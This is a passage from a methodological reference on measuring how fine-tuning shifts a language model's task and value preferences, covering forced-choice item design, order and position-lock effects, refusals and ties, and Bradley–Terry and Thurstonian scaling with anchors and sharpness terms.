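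The improvement came with some loss of accuracy. Scores from the matched pairs usually correlated at 0.50 or better with the personas' intended profiles, but ratings often correlated more strongly. Some of this loss may be because the pairs yielded only thirty judgements, compared with sixty ratings. The experiment also had no unmatched pairs, so it can't separate the effect of matching from the effect of making the models compare statements at all.

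For measuring a preference shift, it is probably worth accepting weaker recovery of the profiles to reduce the effect of the model's tendency to pick answers that look good. A change in that tendency would create a false shift however many answers the researcher collected. If the weaker recovery is mainly due to noise, adding more items would reduce that noise.

The same method works for tasks. A researcher can have several models, or people, rate how good it would look for an assistant to choose each task, and then pair tasks with similar ratings. It also helps to match tasks on difficulty and harmlessness, which were among the strongest predictors of task preferences in Anthropic's tests. But the property under study has to differ within each pair. For example, if tasks are matched on difficulty, the test can't show whether fine-tuning made a model prefer easy tasks.

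The length and tone of the two options are easier to match, but differences are also easy to overlook. Didenko and colleagues audited their own benchmark and found that the second option counted towards the score in 129 of the 141 items they could classify. Second options were also longer, averaging 73 characters against 68 for first options, and contained nearly twice as many hedging words. The options appeared in the same order for every model, so a model that picked the second option ten percentage points more often out of habit would score about eight points higher on those 141 items, whatever its values. An earlier pilot had found no substantial order effects, but its records omit the number of items, the models and the size of the effects.

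### A bad item and its repair

The table shows an invented item from the case that runs through this reference, with invented desirability ratings.

| | First draft | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Carefully proofread a children's hospital's appeal so that it reaches more donors | Proofread a 200-word article about a local library |
| Option B | Write a poem | Write a 200-word poem about a local library |
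| Desirability (1 to 9) | 8.6 and 6.2 | 6.8 and 6.7 |
| Instruction | Say which task you would prefer | Write A or B on the first line, then do that task |
| Order | Proofreading always first | Proofreading first in half the answers |

In the first draft, at least four changes unrelated to proofreading would raise the share of responses that choose it. Fine-tuning might make the model favor charitable causes, longer and more detailed options, tasks with a stated purpose, or the option labeled A.

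The repaired item gives both tasks the same subject and text length, describes them in equally plain words, and requires the model to carry out its choice. The model still has to write the poem from scratch, while the article already exists. Rewording can't remove this difference because it is part of what distinguishes proofreading from writing poetry. Comparing proofreading with several other categories of task shows whether a shift is specific to proofreading or a general move away from original writing.

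### Order effects: indifference or position lock?

Researchers can show each pair in both orders without collecting more answers by splitting the planned answers between the two orders. Repeating a question in one order is no substitute for reversing it. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicated several political science studies, an identical repeat of a comparison produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model chose the second option more often in the first study but had almost no overall lean towards either position in the other, so a correction estimated from one set of items may not work for another.

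The usual remedy is to average the two orders. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) does this and argues that order effects are a way for a model to express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and it chose the car over $1,000. On this view, GPT-4o had no real preference between the car and $3,000, and averaging correctly records that choice as 50:50. The paper also found that averaging made its utility model much better at predicting held-out choices.

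The better predictions are weak evidence for this reading, because averaging would remove a letter bias whatever caused it. The car example is more persuasive, but it has another explanation. Suppose the letter A adds three logits to whichever option it labels, and the model prefers the car to $3,000 by one logit. It will then choose the car 98% of the time when the car is A and 12% of the time when it is B, for an average of 55%. The model usually answers "A" in both orders, but it still has a real preference, and would choose the car 73% of the time without the letter bias. Larger or smaller sums of money would outweigh the bias, as they did with GPT-4o.

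Won and colleagues make a similar objection to averaging. They use the term "position lock" for models that give the same answer letter regardless of which option it labels. Averaging across both option orders gives such a model a score of exactly 50%, which makes it look neutral. This happened with Claude Opus 4.8 on one dilemma, where it answered "B" twenty times out of twenty in each order.

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, such as fairness against loyalty, and collected 40 answers per dilemma, 20 with the options in each order. They counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. The three models that had looked undecided when the researchers averaged the two orders also had the most locked dilemmas. The researchers then retested these three models in setups that allowed more reasoning before the answer.

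| Share of dilemmas locked | Original client | Developer's API | API with reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | no usable answers | 22% |

The averaged choices became more decisive as lock fell. On an index where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means complete consistency, Opus's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the change of client and was 0.64 with reasoning. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

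Reasoning may not explain all of this. It was off for Opus in both of the first two conditions, so the large jump in its index came from something else about the client, possibly the hidden instructions the client adds to each request. Even in the last condition, Opus reasoned on only 18% of prompts. In a further test on Claude Opus 5, higher effort settings made the model reason more often but did not change its lock rate. However, at most one dilemma in 18 was locked even at the lowest setting, so the rate had little room to fall.

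A locked answer doesn't prove indifference, since Opus made clear choices on many of the same dilemmas once its answers were no longer locked. Mazeika and colleagues could still be right about some items. Buchanan and Foster found that menu position and other irrelevant changes visibly affected choices only near indifference, and reasoning might give a model a preference it lacked when answering immediately. Won and colleagues don't regard the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values. A locked item shows only that, in that setting, the letter affected the answer more than the difference between the options did.

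For this reason, they say that every averaged result should come with the model's lock rate, the share of items on which its most common letter is the same in both orders. With 20 answers per order, an indifferent model would appear locked by chance on 34% of items, or about six in 18. Sonnet's original nine locked items out of 18 could be chance, but Opus's eleven probably were not. A model with firm preferences would have almost no locked items by chance, so a rate below 34% doesn't rule out lock.

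### How lock distorts a measured shift

A model's bias towards one answer letter can hide a real preference shift, and a change in that bias can be mistaken for one. The figures below are invented and assume that labelling an option A adds a fixed number of logits to it. Each percentage is the share of responses that choose proofreading, averaged over both option orders.

| Pull towards A (logits) | No preference | After a shift of 0.2 logits | Steady preference of 1 logit |
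|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 53.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 55.1% |

A pull of three logits shrinks the five-point shift to less than one point. Detecting it would then take about five and a half times as many answers as it would without the pull, even if the analysis keeps the two orders separate.

The last column shows the opposite error. If fine-tuning only reduces the pull from three logits to two, the share choosing proofreading rises from 55% to 61%, although the preference has not changed. That rise is larger than the shift the study is meant to detect. It resembles an increase in sharpness, because every existing preference becomes more visible at once.

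Uneven lock has produced a difference like this in real data. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) measured how often models choose text written by a model. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Across all comparisons, the model appeared to favour its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less than the others. Among comparisons that it decided the same way in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions two points more.

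The researcher can estimate the preference and the pull separately instead of averaging them together. If the model chooses proofreading with probability p₁ when it is option A and p₂ when it is option B, then

preference = ½ (logit p₁ + logit p₂)

pull towards A = ½ (logit p₁ − logit p₂).

In the car example, the probabilities of 98.2% and 11.9% give logits of 4 and −2, so the preference is 1 and the pull is 3. A balanced questionnaire uses the same sums and differences to separate trait from bias. The scaling model in *DIAL* (2026) does the equivalent for a whole set of comparisons by adding a term for order.

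The method assumes that the model's bias toward a letter or position is equally strong in both orders. It fails when a model answers "B" every time, because the logit of 0% or 100% is infinite. With an open model, the researcher can read the token probabilities instead. Otherwise the item needs more answers or a different pair of options. A few items that list the same task under both letters are also useful, because any departure from 50% on those must come from the letter or the position.

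Fine-tuning can change which items are locked, so if locked items are dropped separately for each model, the averages before and after can cover different questions. Analysing only the items that are unlocked in both models avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to those items.

The two models also need to run with the same client, instructions and reasoning setting. Moving Opus from its original client to the API, without any fine-tuning, changed its choice rates by an average of 31 percentage points and reversed its majority choice on four of the 18 dilemmas.

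### Ties and refusals

Ruling out ties can affect the conclusion. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisited the finding in *Utility Engineering* that models value some countries above others. A ranking of countries appeared on a four-point answer scale with no neutral option, but the scores became much more uniform on a five-point scale that included a neutral option.

A model could lean slightly towards one country and still choose "neutral" when it can, so a forced-choice ranking may reflect a real preference even if the model often picks "neutral" when allowed. Forced choices are useful for measuring a small preference shift because they bring out these slight leanings, but they show little about what the model would do when free not to choose. A sensible compromise is to use forced choices for the main measurement, then repeat some pairs with an "about the same" option and report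 how often each model takes it.

Counting ties as half a choice for each option can create a false shift in preference. If a model chose proofreading in 73% of comparisons before fine-tuning, and afterward called 20% of comparisons ties but still chose proofreading in 73% of the rest, its score would fall to 68%.

Refusals cause similar trouble. In Won and colleagues' study, Opus refused 74 of the 720 forced choices through the API, sometimes on the grounds that a single letter would misrepresent its judgement. It refused none through the original client. Discarding refusals can bias the result if they are more common for one option. Suppose a model would have split 100 choices evenly between writing a poem and proofreading, but now refuses ten of the times it would have chosen the poem. Proofreading's share of the remaining 90 choices is then 56%. The model may well have become less willing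 to write poems, but this doesn't show that it likes proofreading more, so the report should give the number of refusals alongside the choices.

The program that reads the answers also needs a strict rule for what counts as a choice. Won and colleagues' first version accepted any "A" or "B" anywhere in the text. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 39 answers, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", but the program recorded a letter each time, which made the dilemma look locked. When the researchers counted only answers that began with A or B, 13 remained and the dilemma no longer looked locked. They could make this correction because they had kept the full answers as well as the letters.

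## Turning paired choices into a scale

A forced-choice test produces a list of choices, such as proofreading over a poem or a summary over a translation. A scaling model uses this list to assign each option a utility. The larger the gap between two options' utilities, the more consistently the language model picks the higher one. With this scale, a researcher can combine pairs that started at different choice rates and separate a preference shift from changes in sharpness and position bias, all of which are mixed together in a table of percentages.

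### From a noisy comparison to a choice rate

Both standard scaling models treat a choice as a noisy comparison. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days will not always prefer the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this by assuming that the impression a sample makes varies between occasions around its most common value. The person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so a sample that usually seems slightly worse is sometimes chosen.

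In symbols, option i has an average utility u_i plus a random part e_i that changes with each comparison. The chooser picks i over j whenever u_i + e_i is larger than u_j + e_j. The choice rate therefore depends only on the gap between the averages and the size of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution,

P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j)).

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability (Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%), σ is the spread of each option's random part, and r is the correlation between the two random parts. Thurstone's example of a positive correlation is a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both samples.

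Thurstone also asked whether the observed choice rates could determine all these unknowns. Ten options make 45 pairs, so if every pair had its own correlation, there would be as many correlations as choice rates, with no data left to determine the averages and spreads. If all pairs share one correlation, only 19 unknowns remain: that correlation, nine averages and nine spreads. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Thurstone set the remaining option's average to zero and used its spread as the unit. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data could determine it, and the same question applies to every term in the equation for a before-and-after comparison.

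The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal distribution of the difference with a logistic one, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails. The formula becomes much simpler:

log-odds of choosing i over j = u_i − u_j.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952 in a slightly different form. They gave each option a positive "worth" and made the probability of choosing i equal to its worth divided by the combined worth of the pair. An option worth twice as much as the other is therefore chosen two times out of three, and its utility is the logarithm of its worth. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects many other derivations and shows that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons by one proposed measure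 of simplicity.

When a language model answers with a single letter, softmax produces a log-odds for each pair of options, but the log-odds for different pairs may not be consistent with a single scale. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model describes all 45 log-odds with nine free parameters. This is a strong assumption that needs to be checked against the data.

### When the two scaling models differ

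Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, including in one comparison on typewriter carbon papers. If one unit on the normal model's scale is treated as 1.7 logits, their predicted choice rates never differ by more than about one percentage point. The estimated gap between two options differs more when choices are nearly unanimous. A choice rate of 99.9% implies a gap of 6.9 logits under the Bradley–Terry model and about 5.3 under the rescaled normal model. A researcher who avoids such pairs can mostly ignore the difference between the models.

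Unequal spreads matter more. *Utility Engineering* fits a Thurstonian model in which each outcome's utility has its own average and spread. Suppose two outcomes differ by one unit on average. If both have a spread of 0.5, the language model picks the one with the higher average 92% of the time. If one spread is 2 instead, the rate falls to 69%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the lower rate would give a smaller difference in utility.

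Thurstone similarly argued in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that equal differences produce equal choice rates only when the spreads of impressions are equal. Equal spreads are a safe assumption for identical-looking weights but unlikely for English compositions. Tasks are more like compositions, since a vague task such as "write something about a library" leaves more room for impressions to vary than a precise one does.

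Separate spreads nearly double the number of unknowns, though, and they add another way for a fine-tuned model to differ from the original. The Bradley–Terry model is a sensible default for short tasks with closely matched wording, and it keeps the results in logits. Fitting a Thurstonian model as well shows whether the conclusion depends on assuming equal spreads.

### Why counting wins is not enough

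The Bradley–Terry fit uses only the number of times each option won and the list of comparisons made. Counting wins alone would be easier, but the list of comparisons can change the ranking. In an example from Bradley, a taste test of four versions of a product, version 1 won 66 comparisons and version 3 won 56, yet the fitted utility of version 3 is about 0.75 logits higher. Version 1 had faced the clear favourite, version 2, in 140 of its 251 comparisons, and it lost 39 of its 54 comparisons with version 3.

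Asking every pair equally often removes this problem but leaves another. Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the total number of wins is the same whatever the language model chooses. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) explains that nobody can score high on every trait in a personality test scored this way, because gaining points on one trait means losing them on another. It gives the example of scientists who score low on an aesthetic scale only because they score very high on a theoretical one, which does not show that scientists care less about beauty than other people do.

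The same thing happens in the invented case. Suppose the four task categories start out equally popular, and a researcher asks 100 questions about each of the six pairs of categories. Each category wins 150 times. If the utility of proofreading then rises by 0.2 logits, proofreading wins about 165 times, and translation, summarising and poetry win about 145 times each. A report based on these counts would list one preference that grew and three that shrank, although only one utility changed.

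Quick probes have the same property whenever their percentages add up to 100. In the WildChat experiment described earlier, each answer's probabilities of being supportive, neutral and opposed added up to one. When the neutral probability rose by 0.38, the other two had to fall by a total of 0.38, whatever the training data contained about either stance.

Fixed totals also distort correlations. With k categories whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four categories. Someone who fine-tuned a hundred models and correlated their category scores would find that models that like one kind of task tend to dislike the others, even if no such trade-off existed. The distortion is smaller with more categories, and with thirty the average correlation is only −0.03.

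### What item response theory adds

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, get round the fixed total by modelling the choices instead of sharing out points. They combine Thurstone's noisy comparison with item response theory, a family of methods that estimate the traits of the people taking a test together with the properties of its questions. The utility of a statement for a given person is an average, plus a loading times that person's trait, plus noise. "I keep my paperwork in order" has a positive loading on conscientiousness, and "I struggle to organize my paperwork" has a negative one. If statement i measures trait a and statement k measures trait b, then

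P(i over k) = Φ((c + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²)),

where c is a constant for the pair, the λs are loadings, the ηs are the person's traits and the ψs are the spreads of the noise. The trait scores are now unknowns to estimate, so nothing forces them to add up to a constant.

The method still depends on how the statements are paired. If both statements have positive loadings, the choice mainly reveals the difference between the two traits, so a person who is high on both will answer like a person who is low on both. Pairing a statement that has a positive loading with one that has a negative loading reveals the sum of the traits. With both kinds of pair, the researcher can work out each trait separately.

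In the 2011 paper's simulations, the estimates were more accurate when some pairs combined a positive statement with a negative one. With two unrelated traits and only positive statements, the estimated traits correlated at about 0.6 with the true ones, and doubling the test from 12 pairs to 24 made little difference. When half the pairs mixed positive and negative statements, the correlation was about 0.87 with 12 pairs and 0.92 with 24. With five traits and 30 pairs, the correlation was 0.82 for positive statements only and 0.89 for the mixture.

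Tasks don't have natural opposites in this sense. "I struggle to organize my paperwork" describes the opposite of conscientiousness, but no ordinary task is the opposite of proofreading; a task can only leave proofreading out. Choices between tasks can therefore show only that a model's preference for proofreading has risen relative to other tasks. If fine-tuning raised the appeal of every task by the same amount, no method of scoring these choices could detect it.

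Estimating the loadings in item response theory also requires many respondents. The simulations used 1,000, and Okada and colleagues used 50 personas for each language model. A before-and-after study has only two respondents, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can still use the most useful part of the method by putting both conditions on one scale and estimating the change directly, as Okada and colleagues did when they compared honest answers with answers meant to impress.

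### One equation for both versions

Let i be the option labelled A and j the option labelled B. For both versions of the language model,

log-odds of choosing i over j = s × [(u_i − u_j) + d × (x_i − x_j)] + b.

| Term | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| u | Utility of an option before fine-tuning | Choices across all pairs, after fixing a zero point |
| x | 1 for a proofreading task, 0 for any other task | The researcher, in advance |
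| d | Shift in the utility of proofreading (0 before) | Change in pairs of proofreading and another category |
| s | Sharpness (1 before) | Change in lopsided pairs without proofreading |
| b | Pull towards option A | The same pairs in both orders |

This is a simple variant of the model in the previous section of formulas, where x is a loading that the researcher already knows and d is the change in the trait. Explaining utilities by the properties of the options is also an old idea. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which each log-worth is a sum of measured properties, each multiplied by a coefficient.

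An example with exact choice rates shows how to calculate s and d separately. Before fine-tuning, the model chooses poetry over translation 88.1% of the time, a gap of 2 logits, and proofreading over summarising 50% of the time, a gap of zero. After fine-tuning, the rates are 93.1% and 56.5%, which correspond to gaps of 2.6 and 0.26 logits. Neither poetry nor translation is a proofreading task, so d does not affect that pair, and s is 2.6 / 2 = 1.3. For proofreading and summarising, u_i − u_j is zero, so the new gap equals s × d, and d is 0.26 / 1.3 = 0.2.

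Which number to report depends on the question. The relative utility of proofreading rose by 0.2 on the original scale, but a user who offered the model the even pair would see its choice shift by 0.26 logits. Reporting d and s together gives readers both numbers.

Evenly matched pairs also make the estimate of d less sensitive to small errors in the sharpness, s. Suppose the researcher in the example had misjudged s as 1.2 instead of 1.3. The even pair would give d as 0.22, close to the true 0.2. If proofreading had led by 1 logit before fine-tuning, its log-odds afterwards would be 1.3 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.56, and the estimate of d would be 1.56 / 1.2 − 1 = 0.30.

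With real data, the researcher estimates all the terms at once by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. If s is fixed at 1, this is ordinary logistic regression. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* documents a free package that handles order effects and properties of the options. Estimating s requires a more general fitting program because s multiplies other unknowns.

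Another approach is to fit a separate scale to each version and test whether the scales differ. Bradley illustrates such a test with data from 1952, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the other chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 suggest that diet hardly mattered, but two tasters with the same preferences would differ this much only about 1.5% of the time. The test can show that something changed between two versions of a language model, but greater sharpness alone could make the result significant. The joint equation instead gives the size of one specified change.

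### Estimating position bias

Wang and colleagues included a term like b in their Bradley–Terry fits, and its size varied widely by model and type of choice. When choosing between occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 5.5 logits towards the first option, which multiplied the odds of choosing it by 257. On short questions, the bias was 2.8 logits. Mistral Large had a bias of 4.1 logits towards the first option on the occupational tasks, but 1.4 logits towards the second on the questions. Models that reasoned before answering generally had smaller biases.

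A researcher therefore has to estimate b from the same items as the shift and should let it differ after fine-tuning. Using one value for both versions would make any change in position bias appear in the other terms, particularly if the two orders were not equally common. b is outside the brackets in the equation so that a change in s does not automatically change it. Lowering the sampling temperature would multiply both b and s, so the temperature should be the same for both versions.

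The equation also assumes that the pull is equally strong for every pair. Bradley suggests testing this by comparing the fit with that of a model in which each pair has its own order effect. He adds that the standard models of order effects give no reason to think that showing both orders equally often cancels the bias exactly. The calculations in the section on forced-choice items led to the same conclusion, since averaging over both orders shrinks a real preference instead of recovering it.

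### Anchors and the zero point

Adding the same amount to every utility changes no choice, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Software commonly sets it by making the utilities add up to zero, which is misleading when comparing two models, though harmless when looking at only one.

Suppose one of ten options gains 0.5 logits and the other nine don't change, so the average rises by 0.05. If the program forces each model's utilities to add up to zero, it subtracts that 0.05 from every option in the fine-tuned model. The first option then appears to have gained only 0.45, and the nine unchanged options appear to have lost 0.05 each. With enough data, all nine false losses would become statistically significant.

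The distortion grows with the share of options that move. In the invented example, proofreading makes up a quarter of the tasks, so its gain of 0.2 would look like 0.15, and every other task would seem to lose 0.05. If half the options had gained 0.2, they would seem to rise by 0.1 and the other half to fall by 0.1. The gap between the moved and unmoved options is correct in every case, but how it divides into gains and losses depends on where the zero point is set.

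Anchor items solve this by fixing the zero point. The researcher assumes that these options did not shift and sets their average utility to zero in both models. In the joint equation, every task with x = 0 is an anchor. Taking the zero from a single specimen, as Thurstone did, would be risky here. If that anchor had fallen by 0.1 logits, proofreading would appear to have gained 0.3 instead of 0.2. With twenty anchors, the same fall in one of them would add only 0.005 to the apparent gain.

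Good anchors are very different in content from the fine-tuning data, come from several categories, and cover a range of utilities. The researcher should choose both the anchors and the pairs before looking at the fine-tuned model's answers.

One bad anchor is detectable because it moves relative to the rest, but a shift shared by all the anchors is not. A rise of 0.2 in proofreading produces the same choices as a fall of 0.2 in everything else, so the claim that proofreading rose always depends partly on knowing what the training data contained. Estimating the shift separately against each rival category is a useful precaution. If only poetry had fallen by 0.2, proofreading would gain 0.2 against poetry and nothing against translation or summarising, and a single d of about 0.07 would match none of these shifts.

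### Sharpness and the unit

The unit of the scale is arbitrary, like its zero. Doubling all the utilities and halving the sharpness, s, leaves every choice rate the same, so one language model's choices cannot determine its sharpness. Setting s to 1 for the original model makes that model's consistency the unit, and s after fine-tuning is then the ratio of the fine-tuned model's sharpness to the original's.

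Fitting each version separately causes problems because the program then assumes the same amount of noise in both. Suppose sharpness rises by 30% and nothing else changes. A utility difference of 0.5 logits becomes 0.65 on the new scale, and the choice rate goes from 62.2% to 65.7%. A researcher who tested only this pair would conclude that the preference had grown by 3.5 percentage points. But the model still ranks the options the same way, and the difference is the same size relative to all the others.

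A true shift of 0.15 logits would produce the same 65.7%. As in the earlier comparison with poetry, we can distinguish a true shift from greater sharpness by looking at pairs in which proofreading trails. Averaging over many pairs helps only if proofreading leads and trails about equally often. If it leads in most pairs, greater sharpness alone will raise its average percentage.

Published measures of preference strength often combine utility and sharpness. Wang and colleagues, for example, measure strength as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%, and find that it increases with capability. More capable models could have larger differences in utility between options, or they could follow the same differences more consistently. The distinction hardly matters for a general claim about decisiveness, but it is essential for a claim that fine-tuning strengthened a particular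 preference.

Correlations have the opposite weakness, because they ignore sharpness. *Utility Engineering* fitted utilities for two GPT models at several temperatures and found that they correlated above 0.99. This shows that the ranking is stable, but multiplying all the utilities by 1.3 would give a new set that correlates perfectly with the old one. Small shifts also barely lower the correlation. If utilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit and a quarter of the options gain 0.2 logits, the old and new utilities still correlate at about 0.996, so a very high correlation between utilities before and after fine-tuning is no evidence against a shift of this size.

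### Choosing which pairs to ask

Comparing every option with every other one takes many more comparisons as the list grows. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, another of Thurstone's papers, notes that twenty options need 190 comparisons. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million answers.

Most of these comparisons are unnecessary if the rest form a connected design, which Bradley defines as one in which no group of options is cut off from all the others. In the taste test, nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but both had been compared with versions 1 and 2, so the fit could still predict that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time.

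Wang and colleagues' question set lacked such links. They compared each question only with the questions that had the same number in the other nine categories, which created twenty separate groups of ten. A penalty on large utilities let the program place all 200 questions on one scale, but the answers contained no information about how the groups compared. The best question in a dull group could therefore get the same score as the best in an interesting one. They recognised this and used only comparisons within groups to measure coherence and strength. The problem doesn't affect their category averages either, because every group contained one question from each category. A few comparisons across groups would have linked the whole set.

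Penalties also pull estimates towards zero, more strongly when there are fewer answers, so they need care in a study of small shifts. It is safer to penalise the utilities but not d. Some penalty or correction is often necessary, because an option that wins every comparison would otherwise have an infinite utility. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* includes a bias-reduced estimation method for such cases.

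The best connected design depends on which term the researcher wants to measure. Evenly matched pairs of proofreading and another task are best for measuring d. To reach the same precision in logits, a pair with an 80% choice rate needs about 1.6 times as many answers as an even pair, and a pair at 95% needs about five times as many. Lopsided pairs of anchors are better for measuring sharpness, s, because s multiplies the utility gap and has no effect when the gap is zero. If the original utilities are well measured, the most informative gap is about 2.4 logits, which corresponds to a choice rate of 92%. One answer to such a pair gives as much information about s as seven answers to a pair 0.5 logits apart.

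Bradley notes that balanced designs are the most efficient when all comparisons are of equal interest. With four categories, if each combination of two is asked about equally often, half the questions compare proofreading with an anchor and half compare two anchors. This split is reasonable here because both d and s need data. The pilot can then supply close pairs for the proofreading questions and a mixture of close and lopsided pairs for the anchor questions.

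*Utility Engineering* uses the model's earlier answers to choose which pairs to ask about next. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fits utilities to the answers. It then looks for new pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and have been in few comparisons so far, asks about those, refits and repeats. For the same number of questions, utilities fitted this way predicted the models' choices better than utilities fitted to randomly selected pairs.

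A study of preference shifts should run this procedure only on the pilot, then give both versions of the model the same fixed list of pairs. If the lists differed, their differences could look like differences between the models. Using the same list also makes errors in the scale largely cancel. For example, if the original model chooses a particular poem more often than its utility predicts, the fine-tuned model will probably do the same. The adaptive method avoids lopsided pairs, so the researcher has to add some. It is best to skip the method's optional last step, which fills in unasked pairs with confident predictions from the fitted utilities, because predictions add no new evidence about a shift.

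The order within each pair also matters. An online tutorial by the blogger jss367 applies the *Utility Engineering* approach to 200 simple lotteries, which make 19,900 pairs. Its code shuffles the list of pairs, but it always makes the lower-numbered lottery option A and asks for only one answer per pair. If the language model favoured option A regardless of its content, lower-numbered lotteries would get higher utilities, and no later analysis could separate that bias from a preference. Reversing a random half of the pairs would have fixed this without adding questions.

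### Fitting token probabilities instead of answers

When a language model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can use them in place of sampled answers. For each prompt, the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B" gives a choice rate p directly. If q is the rate that the joint equation predicts, the program finds the terms that minimise the total of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

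This quantity is called cross-entropy. With sampled answers, p is 1 or 0 for each answer, and minimising the total is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. *Utility Engineering* also uses this formula to retrain a language model so that its answers match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. In that case, p comes from the assembly's votes, and training adjusts the language model's probabilities.

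There is no sampling noise to average out, so one reading in each order is enough, and the same budget can cover many more pairs and wordings.

The program could also fit the log-odds directly by least squares, which is faster but gives extreme pairs too much influence. A change from 99.9% to 99.99% is 2.3 logits, more than ten times the invented shift, and no user would notice it. Cross-entropy gives such pairs much less weight.

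The usual formula for the standard error no longer applies, because it depends on the number of answers, and any count of answers assigned to a probability would be arbitrary. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of items and wordings. The researcher can estimate it with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing whole items at random from the set, with replacement, and refitting the equation each time. Each draw should keep together both orders of an item and its answers before and after fine-tuning.

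Token probabilities are useful only if the first token is the model's choice. The researcher should check that "A" and "B", including variants such as a letter with a space before it, together account for nearly all the probability. If fine-tuning moves probability from the letters to the start of a refusal, dividing each letter's probability by their sum hides the change. The researcher should therefore report the combined probability, just as they would report the number of refusals when sampling answers.

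When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes its answer letter, so the letter's probability is close to 0% or 100%. That probability applies only to one line of reasoning. To estimate the overall choice rate, the researcher has to sample the reasoning several times and average the results, which brings back much of the sampling noise.

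## Checking whether one ordering describes the model

A utility scale assumes that all of a language model's choices come from one ordering of the options plus random noise. Fitting software produces a scale whether or not this is true. If the model switches between orderings, a rise of 0.2 logits for proofreading could mean that proofreading became more attractive, or that the model now more often uses an ordering that ranks proofreading highly.

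### Predicting held-out choices

A researcher can test the assumption by fitting utilities to most of the pairs and predicting the choices on the rest. *Utility Engineering* did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and found that the predictions became more accurate as models got larger. The study also trained a linear formula to estimate each outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, the formula's predictions came close to those of the fitted utilities.

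*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fit on other outcomes, including saving people of different religions and animals of different species. It holds out 5% of the pairs in each set. In all 28 combinations of model and outcome set, the utilities identified the favoured option in at least 85% of the held-out pairs.

This kind of accuracy is too coarse for a study of small shifts. A prediction counts as correct whenever it puts the more popular option above 50%, so predictions of 51% and 99% score the same. Accuracy is also unreliable on close pairs, where small shifts are easiest to see. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, uses accuracy to measure coherence, with ten answers for each of 10,296 pairs of scenarios. If the true choice rate is 55%, the less popular option gets a majority of the ten answers 26% of the time, so even a perfect scale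 would often seem wrong on such pairs.

The average squared gap between predicted and observed choice rates is a better score. Calculating the same score on data simulated from the fitted scale shows how much of the gap is sampling noise.

### Counting cycles

If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ordering can describe its preferences. A model with no preferences, choosing at random, would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples. In *Utility Engineering*, the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. Wang and colleagues, who had models carry out the tasks they chose, also found fewer cycles in more capable models.

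Cycles are more common in some other settings. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Buchanan and Foster found a rate of at most about 4% in their study of investment choices.

Song and colleagues tested twenty models on gambles that psychologists had designed to provoke cycles. Each small improvement in the odds of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. The models produced cycles in 330 of 6,000 triples (5.5%). Two-thirds of these cycles followed a pattern also seen in people, who may choose the bigger prize when the odds look similar and the better odds when the odds clearly differ. Such a rule produces cycles even without noise or switching between orderings.

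A falling cycle rate doesn't always mean that a model's preferences have become more orderly. If three options are spaced one logit apart and the model answers each pair once, it will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. Doubling the gaps cuts this to 3%, although the ordering is the same. Position bias can also raise the rate, because a model that always picks the same position seems to choose at random when the order of the options is randomized.

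### Strong stochastic transitivity

Cycle counts consider only which option wins. A stricter condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, also considers by how much:

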